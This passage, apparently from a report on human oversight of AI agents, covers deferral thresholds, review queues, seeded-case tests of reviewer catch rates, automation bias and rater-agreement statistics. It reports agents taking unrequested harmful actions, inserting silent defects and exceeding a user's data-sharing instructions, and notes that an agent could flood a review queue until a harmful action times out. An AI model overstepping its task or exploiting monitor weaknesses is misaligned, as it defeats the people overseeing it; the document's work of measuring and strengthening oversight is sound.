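All of these calculations assume that a person eventually reviews every flag held for review. Research on classifiers began with the different problem of when a machine should decline to answer. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule, known as the reject option, in papers from 1957 and 1970. Suppose that a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c. If the machine's most likely answer has probability m of being right, giving it carries an average penalty of 1 − m. The machine should therefore decline when 1 − m is greater than c, which is the same as m being below 1 − c.

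*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question with c = 0.2. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and declines to answer in between. It doesn't need to distinguish a probability of 0.88 from one of 0.96, because both lead to "yes".

Missing a breach and wrongly stopping a harmless action seldom do equal harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed breach costs $1,000, a wrongful stop costs $50 and a human review costs $5. If p is the probability that a flagged action is a breach, letting it through costs $1,000p on average and stopping it costs $50(1 − p). Review is the cheapest option when both exceed $5, which happens when p is between 0.5% and 90%. With these figures, a person should therefore review a flag even if the monitor gives a 99% probability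 that the action is harmless.

Chow's rule performs poorly when its probability estimates contain significant errors, according to earlier findings cited in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010). The rule also does not limit how many cases the machine declines. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a model by Tadeusz Pietraszek that minimises the cost of errors while keeping the share of declined cases below a set value. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) likewise chooses thresholds to fit a review budget, but it assumes that the probabilities are accurate and the reviewers are always right.

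To find a good confidence threshold, a team needs human ratings for cases above and below it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers accepted an AI rating when the AI's confidence was above the threshold and used human ratings otherwise. They had people rate all 1,918 examples, so they could compare every possible threshold afterwards. A team that collects human ratings only for the cases it already refers to people can't tell whether it should refer more.

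Chow's rule puts a price on declining but takes no account of whether the person who gets the case will do better. Learning to defer, which researchers developed from 2018 onwards, includes the person's ability. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the basic rule. The system refers a case when

probability that the person is right ≥ probability that the model's best answer is right

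If the model is 70% likely to be right about a vague instruction and the reviewer 65%, the model decides the case, although Chow's rule with c = 0.2 would refer it to the reviewer. If the model is 95% likely to be right and the reviewer 97%, the reviewer decides. Mou and colleagues extend the rule to reviewers whose accuracy changes during the day.

The basic rule does not account for the reviewer's time. It gives the same priority to a case where the model is 95% likely to be right and the reviewer 97% as to one where the model is 50% likely to be right and the reviewer 90%. Reviewers who are better than the model at everything would receive every case. A fee for each referral corrects part of this. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), asking an expert is worthwhile only when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. With a fee worth five percentage points of accuracy, the first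 case would no longer go to the reviewer.

### A price that rises with the queue

A fixed penalty for each referral is still too simple when reviewers are busy, because each referral also delays other cases. Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied this problem for social media in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer.

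In their model, the AI system first decides whether a post stays up based on its expected harm, which is the same choice as letting an agent run or pausing it. The system then estimates how much loss a human review could avoid over the time people would see the post. It refers the post if a weighted version of that loss exceeds the delay the referral would cause, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. The same post might therefore go to a person when few similar posts are waiting but not when many are. Fixed thresholds can't adjust in this way, so they overload reviewers when many doubtful posts arrive and leave them idle when few do.

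Lykouris and Weng proved that relying only on the AI or only on people can produce an extra loss that grows at least in proportion to the longest time a post stays in view. Under their rule, the extra loss grows no faster than the square root of that time, so if posts stay in view 100 times longer, the guaranteed limit on the loss rises tenfold. When the system must also learn which posts are harmful, it sends some posts to people mainly to get a label, because posts it handles alone never get one. It keeps at most one such post in the queue at a time.

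*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a language model that answers questions. The system refers an answer for review when the expected cost of an error exceeds the marginal cost of referral, which is the price of the review plus the expected cost of the extra congestion.

In an invented example, an error carries a penalty of 100, a review carries a penalty of 10, each waiting question adds 2 per round, and the experts finish one review per round. If no more questions arrive, adding the nth question to the queue raises the total waiting penalty by 2n. When the queue is empty, a referral adds a penalty of 12, so the system should refer any answer that is less than 88% likely to be right. When 19 questions are already waiting, a referral adds 50 and the threshold falls to 50%. If more questions are coming, the threshold should be lower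 still, because a referral delays them too.

In simulated tests on medical exam questions, Saketos and colleagues found that taking the queue into account greatly reduced the loss when the experts fell behind, but made no difference when they finished each referral before the next question arrived. Like Lykouris and Weng, they assume that human reviewers always find the right answer. If reviewers can make mistakes, a referral would be worth less, and the system should refer less often.

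### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

The number of referrals also depends on how well the AI system's confidence separates its mistakes from its correct answers. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and verdicts below a confidence threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

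On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of only 29.6%. Chatrath and colleagues attribute this difference in review to how well each model's stated confidence separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones. When one correct and one incorrect verdict were picked at random, Sonnet 5's confidence was higher for the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

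No clinician reviewed these cases, and the researchers instead assumed that human review would succeed 90% of the time. At that rate, sending a random fifth of the cases to review would bring either system to 76% on average. The review shares are higher than a fifth because the researchers aimed for 81% when they set the thresholds, so that the result would hold up on new cases. Reaching 81% with random referrals would require reviewing almost half the cases, so using the stated confidence saved work for both systems, and more for Sonnet 5.

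Comparing systems at a single target is also noisy. Two other systems, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3, were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence scores predicted its mistakes better. Yet Qwen needed 61.9% of cases reviewed, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because Qwen gave many cases the same confidence score and its nearest usable threshold far exceeded the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

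The study counts reviews but does not measure waiting time, which can differ far more. The hypothetical desk of five reviewers from the previous section can finish 30 cases an hour. If it receives referrals from a system that handles 75 cases an hour, a referral rate of 29.6% sends it about 22 cases an hour, and the mean wait is three and a half minutes. At 39.2%, it receives about 29 cases an hour, and the mean wait is more than an hour and a half.

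### When nobody answers

AWS warns that agents can stall indefinitely when approval systems have no time limit. It recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default.

The safe default depends on the action. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, H the damage it would do if harmful, and R the loss from refusing it if it is harmless. Refusing is better when p·H exceeds (1 − p)·R. Suppose p = 0.01 and R = 20. If the action could do 10,000 in damage, the expected harm is 100 and the expected loss from refusing is 19.80, so the system should refuse. If it could do only 500 in damage, the expected harm is 5, so the system should allow it.

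Refusing by default is easiest to defend when the action is irreversible and the agent can ask again later, as with deleting old files. Allowing by default is defensible when someone can easily reverse the action and will review it afterwards. It may also be right when inaction is more dangerous, as with installing a security fix during an attack. The comparison of p/(1 − p) with s/h still applies to an agent that is already paused, so if pausing was the better choice at the start, it remains so until those values change.

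An unanswered request doesn't show whether the action is safe. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, a post on an independent blog, that Codex treats a timed-out automated review as a denial. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's official documentation, Codex reports timeouts separately from explicit denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. After an explicit denial, Codex gives the agent a stronger instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. Logs of human review also need to separate timeouts from denials, or a reviewer's absence will be counted as a judgment.

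Each default also changes how people and agents behave. If unanswered requests are approved, an agent that raises many flags can lengthen the queue until a harmful action times out and goes through. If they are denied, users may look for ways around the approval system. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had defeated the purpose of manual approval by allowing every command that begins with the word "python".

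The time limit affects how often the default applies. At the invented desk, when 24 flags arrive an hour, 5% of cases wait at least 24 minutes and would reach a 24-minute limit. At 29 flags an hour, more than half would exceed it, assuming reviewers still worked through every case after its limit had passed. Every action would still appear to have human approval, but most decisions would come from the default. The team should therefore report how many decisions came from the default, especially on its busiest days.

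## Testing whether reviewers catch what they are shown

An approval doesn't prove that the reviewer would have stopped a dangerous action. To find out, an organisation has to measure the catch rate, which is the share of bad cases shown to reviewers that they identify. It can't calculate this rate from its ordinary review records, because nobody knows how many bad cases reviewers approved.

### What an approval rate can hide

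In a hypothetical case, one permission prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers refuse 3% of the harmless ones. Reviewers who catch 90% of the dangerous prompts would approve 96.9% of all prompts, while those who catch only 10% would approve 97.0%. A manager could not use the approval rate to tell good review from nearly useless review. A reviewer who never made a mistake would approve 99.9%, so a very high rate can be a good sign.

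Short review times are just as ambiguous. A developer can recognise a file-listing command in a second, and reading it for a minute would add nothing. Repeated approvals don't show that users trust the agent, either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that such approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

The approval rate also leaves out every prompt that users have switched off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of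 these, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, approving a routine-looking prompt to run "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code the script contains.

### How to run a seeded-case test

A seeded case is a case with a known fault, placed among real cases to measure how often reviewers catch such faults. For years, airports have used software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and immediately tells the screener whether they caught it. Clinical laboratories test samples whose contents an outside body already knows, sometimes disguised as patient samples. Ordinary records can't show how many faults people miss in either setting, because real faults are too rare and too often go unnoticed.

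Seeded faults should resemble the ones agents actually make. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the visible symptom came much later. Most faults were wrong decisions or invented facts. A realistic seeded case therefore often needs an early fault and a final request that looks normal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, some steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer can catch the fault only by tracing the attachment's contents to their source.

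Researchers also have to settle the right answer to each test case in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. The 34 people who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the required ones. But 30 of them approved one of the seven, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome even though they hadn't asked for it. Excluding that call raises the catch rate to 68%. Catch rates should leave out cases on which reasonable reviewers differ, and a separate study of disagreement can cover them.

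Seeded cases should arrive through the normal queue at random times, and approving one should cause no harm. The organisation has to mark them in the log so it can remove them before using the labels for training.

The test must record false alarms as well as catches, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every fault. Some apparent false alarms are real faults that nobody planted. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 documents and counted any other error a reviewer correctly found as a false alarm. A second person should therefore check each refused case that had no planted fault before anyone counts the refusal as a mistake.

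### How much a catch rate can prove

In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people programmed with a coding agent that sometimes introduced silent defects, which still passed the visible checks. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. Even if all 71 results were independent, the 95% interval would run from 29% to 51%.

A perfect score should also be reported with a confidence interval. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies a statistical rule of thumb to checked work. After k clean results in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/k at 95% confidence. A team that catches all 30 of its seeded cases could therefore still be missing nearly one fault in ten.

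Several judgments by the same person are not independent observations. Someone who approves by reflex will probably miss most of the faults they see, and a cautious colleague will catch most of them, so the tenth case from either person adds less information than the first case from somebody new. If each person judges m cases and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person, the variance of the catch rate is larger than it would be for independent judgments by a factor of

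1 + (m − 1)ρ

Yan's 34 participants made 238 judgments about actions that went too far. If these judgments were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. If each participant's judgments had a correlation of 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the variance would be 2.2 times as large and the margin would grow to about 9 points. If each participant gave the same answer every time, the 238 judgments would provide only as much information as 34 independent ones.

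Different reviewers' judgments of the same fault are also correlated. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 8% of the silent defects in one programming task and 75% in another. A test that reused a single fault would mostly measure how hard that fault was. An organisation needs many reviewers and many different faults, and its statistical model should account for both, as Hossain and colleagues' model does.

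### Anthropic's trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest recent test of this sort in August 2026 to explain why it was making automated approval the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

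The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The 95% intervals are about 12% to 16% for the testers and 87% to 91% for the classifier, so chance can't explain the gap.

Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so no tester is counted more than once. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If a few commands appeared hundreds of times, the intervals are too narrow, particularly for the classifier, which might give the same result every time a command is repeated.

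The company also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. The testers caught 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Adding them as a second check behind the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product to support a decision to change it, although the vendor recorded the testers' answers. The company gives no false-alarm rate from the trial for either the classifier or the testers. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by employees, which suggests that it doesn't score well merely by blocking everything. There is no comparable figure for the testers.

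The setting could have pushed the human result in either direction. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. But none of their own code was at risk, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month's work. The 13.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about experienced engineers working on their own systems. It is stronger evidence about people who click through prompts with little at stake. The testers missed commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

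Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety pipeline flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own approval mode, so differences between the users or their work may explain part of the gap.

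### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer can miss a fault because it looks the same to them as a harmless case, or because it seems odd but not odd enough to refuse. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

The theory assumes that each case gives the reviewer some amount of evidence of danger. Harmless cases vary around a low average and dangerous ones around a higher average. The reviewer refuses any case whose evidence exceeds a personal threshold. Let H be the catch rate, F the share of harmless cases refused, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then

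Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Threshold: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

A reviewer with a sensitivity of zero can't tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. Reviewers lean towards approval if their threshold is above zero and towards refusal if it is below zero.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment provides the numbers. They recruited 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. A quarter of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt, and another quarter saw the exact details of the action. The third group also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. The last group saw the same facts as the third, but with a sentence stating the combined effect of the steps. These are the results, with sensitivity and threshold calculated from the published counts:

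| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity | Threshold | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Statement of combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

The catch rate rises by 31 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, partly because people were more willing to refuse requests. If sensitivity had stayed at 1.26 and people had refused 14.2% of the harmless requests, they would have caught about 57% of the unsafe ones. The lower threshold for refusing therefore accounts for roughly 12 of the 31 points, and better discrimination between harmless and unsafe requests accounts for the rest. The split is approximate because the figures pool people whose thresholds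 differ.

The same formulas show that the testers' sensitivity in Anthropic's trial depends on the missing false-alarm rate. If they refused 3% of ordinary prompts, as Claude Code's users do, their sensitivity was about 0.8. If they refused 13.6%, their sensitivity was zero, meaning they were refusing at random.

Low sensitivity and a high threshold need different remedies. Clearer information can raise sensitivity. A manager can lower the threshold by telling reviewers that a false alarm does little harm, but without better information, reviewers will catch more problems only by raising more false alarms.

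### Rare faults and long sessions

Reviewers who rarely see a fault have good reason to set a high threshold. If p is the share of cases that are dangerous, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss] ÷ d′

A hypothetical reviewer has a sensitivity of 2 and treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. If half the cases are dangerous, the best threshold is zero and the reviewer catches 84% of them. If one case in 100 is dangerous, the best threshold rises to 2.3 and the reviewer catches only 10%, despite being just as able to recognise danger. If one case in 100 is dangerous but a miss is 100 times worse than a false alarm, the best threshold returns to almost zero, and the reviewer again catches 84% of dangerous cases but refuses 16% of harmless ones.

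*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites earlier research in which human inspectors missed rare targets disproportionately often, and argues that AI may therefore become harder to check as it becomes more accurate. The recent experiments fit this pattern. People caught 45% to 76% of unsafe requests when half of all requests were unsafe, about 60% when seven actions in 18 went too far, and 14% when a session contained only one dangerous command. The experiments also used different participants and different kinds of faults, so they can't show how much of the decline was due to rarity.

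Seeding test cases makes faults more common. If one real case in 1,000 is dangerous and the organisation makes one case in 50 a seeded one, reviewers encounter faults about 21 times as often as they would without seeding. This may keep them alert, but the catch rate measured under regular seeding may not hold if the seeding stops.

Approval fatigue is a different problem, in which people stop paying close attention because they have answered many prompts. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the command appeared or how many testers saw it late. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts when they saw it may have been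 faster and less careful from the start.

Performance doesn't always decline during a session. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of texts and picked the one that seemed human. Their accuracy was almost identical early, midway and late in a session, but it was close to chance throughout, so it had little room to fall. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that a visible failure may make people more attentive only briefly, though the numbers are small.

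### Trust in the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses it alongside approval fatigue as a reason why having a human present doesn't guarantee oversight. Unlike approval fatigue, automation bias can affect a well-rested reviewer on the first case of the day.

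People often trust code too much because it passes tests. Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers sometimes treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct. Dissanayake and colleagues told their participants that the visible checks covered only basic functions, but participants still handed over 43 of the 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of those 43 cases, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

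An organisation can test for automation bias by giving reviewers the same seeded case and randomly choosing which of them also see a reassuring message, such as "automated check passed". The difference in catch rates between the two groups measures the message's effect. Randomly varying where seeded cases appear in a session would similarly measure the effect of fatigue.

### Time per case and accuracy

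Slower judgments are often more accurate. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of how people judge AI-generated disinformation, participants correctly judged whether content was true in 74.1% of answers that took more than 34 seconds, compared with 67.3% of faster ones. The study reports this as an association, not a causal effect. Easy and hard items may take different amounts of time, and careful people may be both slower and more accurate.

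Dissanayake and colleagues found a larger difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But participants who found a defect then had to fix it, so part of the extra time was a result of finding the defect rather than the reason they found it. They also spent 62% of their time not typing when they resolved the defect, compared with 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

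In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the statement of combined effect were about five seconds faster than those who saw the full log, and they caught slightly more. Well-organised evidence can save time without an obvious loss of accuracy, so faster reviews aren't necessarily worse.

Lijo offers a simple model of checking. If a fault is present and takes an average of κ minutes to find, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

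1 − e^(−V/κ)

With κ = 5, a reviewer finds 70% of faults in six minutes and 80% in eight. The model also implies that careful people should check less when they expect fewer faults. In Lijo's example, a missed fault adds ten hours of later work and a repair takes ten minutes. The best checking time is then about nine minutes if 5% of drafts are faulty, and less than one minute if 1% are. If both the true and the believed error rates are high enough to justify checking, someone who underestimates the rate tenfold will check for 11.5 minutes less and let through ten times as many faults. The curve is an assumption, and Lijo tested the model's predictions only on AI reviewers.

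To measure how a faster pace affects its own reviewers, an organisation would have to assign the pace at random and compare the share of seeded cases that reviewers catch at each pace. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% with reasonable certainty takes about 300 seeded cases at each pace, and more if each reviewer judges many of them.

### Commands, plans and consequences

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, but Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The contrast suggests that it matters whether users review a plan or a single command. Unlike many commands, a plan states what the agent intends to do in terms the user can compare with what they wanted.

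The two figures don't show that people are better at catching danger in plans. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, but they seldom have a reason to object to a safe file listing. A fair comparison would place the same fault in a plan and in a command, and count how many people caught it in each.

An agent's actions may also differ from the plan a reviewer approved. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code change, which lets a reviewer compare the two.

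Showing people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them answer more carefully. Some of Yan's participants set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and "allow" or "never" for the rest. They received 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 for the group that decided on each action individually. Yet they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. Part of this difference may arise because people who had chosen "never" for a type of action weren't asked about it. Even so, the group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach in total.

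Reviewers could also be shown a one-sentence statement of combined effect, as in Hossain and colleagues' study. Compared with the full log, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, each group approved seven unsafe requests out of 30, so a single sentence may not be enough to explain a long chain.

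### The limits of seeded cases

Artificial faults may be easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), AI reviewers of computer-chip designs missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones in the same designs, possibly because an artificial bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a real one sits inside plausible-looking code written by an AI model. In Anthropic's earlier tests, a classifier similarly missed 17% of real dangerous actions but 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data, although the two sets contained different types of danger. No comparable measurement exists for people who oversee agents.

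Teams can avoid part of this problem by replaying real incidents with the dangerous effect disabled. If they have to invent faults, they can grade them by subtlety. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates injected bugs from 1, for open sabotage with made-up comments as cover, to 5, for faults that resemble honest mistakes. If reviewers catch most of the crude faults but few of the subtle ones, an overall catch rate would be misleading. Even good seeded cases contain only faults that somebody thought of or had already noticed, which is one reason to also sample unflagged cases.

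Reviewers may behave differently if they suspect a test. After the first half of their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects that participants resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants may have learned to check better, or they may have realised that the study contained hidden defects. Workplace tests have the same ambiguity, because reviewers who learn to recognise seeded cases, for instance by an odd file name, will score well on them without improving on real ones.

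Telling reviewers that some cases are seeded, but not which ones, is fairer than secrecy and easier to sustain. It also allows reviewers to learn straight away whether they caught a seeded fault, unlike the tutors Faas and colleagues followed, who couldn't tell whether their work mattered.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, and says the system should enable these people to remain aware of it.

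Requiring reviewers to be aware of automation bias is weaker than requiring them to catch faults. A training slide about the bias might help a company meet the duty even if its reviewers still missed most faults. The article sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't require a seeded-case test. Mitchell and colleagues criticize such rules more broadly for barely addressing whether people can realistically do what is required of them at each decision.

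The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as AI that helps to grade students, so many coding agents fall outside it. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 set two start dates for the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas that the Act lists, including education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

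## Measuring agreement between reviewers

A catch rate requires cases with a known right answer, and subjective labelling tasks often have none. An organisation can instead give the same cases to several reviewers and measure inter-annotator agreement, most simply as the percentage of cases on which their labels match. A high percentage may mean that the reviewers judge alike, or only that nearly every case is harmless and they usually answer "safe". Statisticians have proposed several corrections for this, but the same labels can look excellent under one correction and almost worthless under another.

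### How to run the comparison

The organisation should draw cases at random from those whose labels it plans to use. If it picks cases that seem difficult, agreement will probably look lower than it is in everyday work. It can include extra harmful cases, as long as it weights the results to match the true proportions.

Each reviewer then labels the cases without seeing anyone else's answers. The calculation must use these first answers, because reviewers who have already settled their differences will agree on almost everything. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic-language models, measured agreement on 1,440 model responses before anyone resolved the differences.

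The next step is to count how often each combination of answers occurred. These are two invented sets of 100 cases:

| Set | Both "harmful" | Both "safe" | Only reviewer A "harmful" | Only reviewer B "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Rare harm | 2 | 88 | 5 | 5 |

The reviewers agree on 90% of cases in both sets. In the balanced set, reviewer A calls 50 cases harmful and reviewer B confirms 45 of them. In the rare-harm set, A calls 7 cases harmful and B confirms only 2.

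The counts also show whether one reviewer uses a label more often than another, which a single agreement figure does not. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026), an AI classifier sorted language models' apparent errors by cause, and one of the researchers sorted 250 of them again without seeing the classifier's labels. The researcher attributed 15.2% of the 250 to scoring software that had failed to recognise a correct answer, while the classifier attributed only 3.2% of the full set to that cause.

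After checking the counts, the organisation can choose a coefficient that suits its data and calculate an interval for it.

### What each coefficient counts as chance

Most coefficients compare the observed agreement, A, with the agreement expected by chance, C:

coefficient = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

A result of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the agreement chance would produce, and a negative result means less than that. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define C.

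Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two reviewers. Its chance agreement is what would result if both answered at random but used each label as often as they really did. If a and b are the shares of cases that the two reviewers call harmful, then

C = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)

In the balanced set, C is 0.5 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. In the rare-harm set, each reviewer calls 7% of cases harmful, so C is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.870 and kappa is only 0.030/0.130 = 0.23.

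Fleiss' kappa works with any fixed number of reviewers per case. For each case, it takes the share of pairs of reviewers who agree. If three reviewers split two to one, one pair in three agrees, so the case scores 1/3. In general, if r reviewers label a case and rₖ of them choose label k, the case scores

Σ rₖ(rₖ − 1) ÷ [r(r − 1)]

A is the average score. C is the sum of qₖ², where qₖ is the share of all reviewers' labels that are label k. Fleiss' kappa therefore assumes that all reviewers use the labels at the same rates. If two reviewers use them at different rates, Cohen's kappa is slightly higher for the same number of matches. In both invented sets, the reviewers use the labels at the same rates, so the two kappas are equal.

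Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha in terms of disagreement:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the recorded labels would differ. The rare-harm set has 200 labels, 14 "harmful" and 186 "safe". Of the 19,900 possible pairs, 14 × 186 = 2,604, or 13.1%, contain one of each. The reviewers disagreed 10% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.100/0.131 = 0.24. Alpha for the balanced set is 0.80. With complete data, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical.

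Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa differ more when labels are missing. Alpha can use any case that has at least two labels, while the basic Fleiss formula needs the same number of labels for every case, so analysts usually drop the incomplete ones. If five reviewers each skip a random half of the cases, only about three cases in 100 have all five labels. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated data with half of the labels missing at random and found that alpha stayed accurate while Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20%.

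But labels are seldom missing at random. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) used a panel of five judges to decide whether prompts asked for working code or only for knowledge. For 123 of the 6,675 prompts, at least one judge refused or otherwise failed to give a valid label, and Fleiss' kappa leaves those prompts out. Krippendorff's alpha could include them, but it couldn't recover the missing labels, and agreement might have been lower on exactly those prompts.

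Kilem Gwet's AC1 uses a different idea of chance. If q is the average share of cases that the reviewers call harmful, then

C = 2q(1 − q)

In the balanced set, C is again 0.5 and AC1 is 0.80. In the rare-harm set, C is 0.130, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.13)/0.87 = 0.89. For K labels, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives C as the sum of qₖ(1 − qₖ) divided by K − 1.

Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, recommend choosing a coefficient by the type of answer and the number of reviewers. For the basic versions, the choices are:

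| Measure | What it takes as chance agreement | More than two reviewers | Missing labels | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | None | Yes, averaged over pairs | Yes, with two labels a case | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Random answers at each reviewer's own rates | No | No | Yes, with weights |
| Fleiss' kappa | Random answers at the group's rates | Yes | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | A random shuffle of all recorded labels | Yes | Yes, with two labels a case | Yes |
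| Gwet's AC1 | Matches that involve a guess | Yes | No | Through a related version, AC2 |

### Which to trust when harm is rare

Kappa is low in the rare-harm set because two people who each picked seven cases at random would agree on 87% of all cases. The reviewers agreed on 90%, only three points above chance out of a possible 13.

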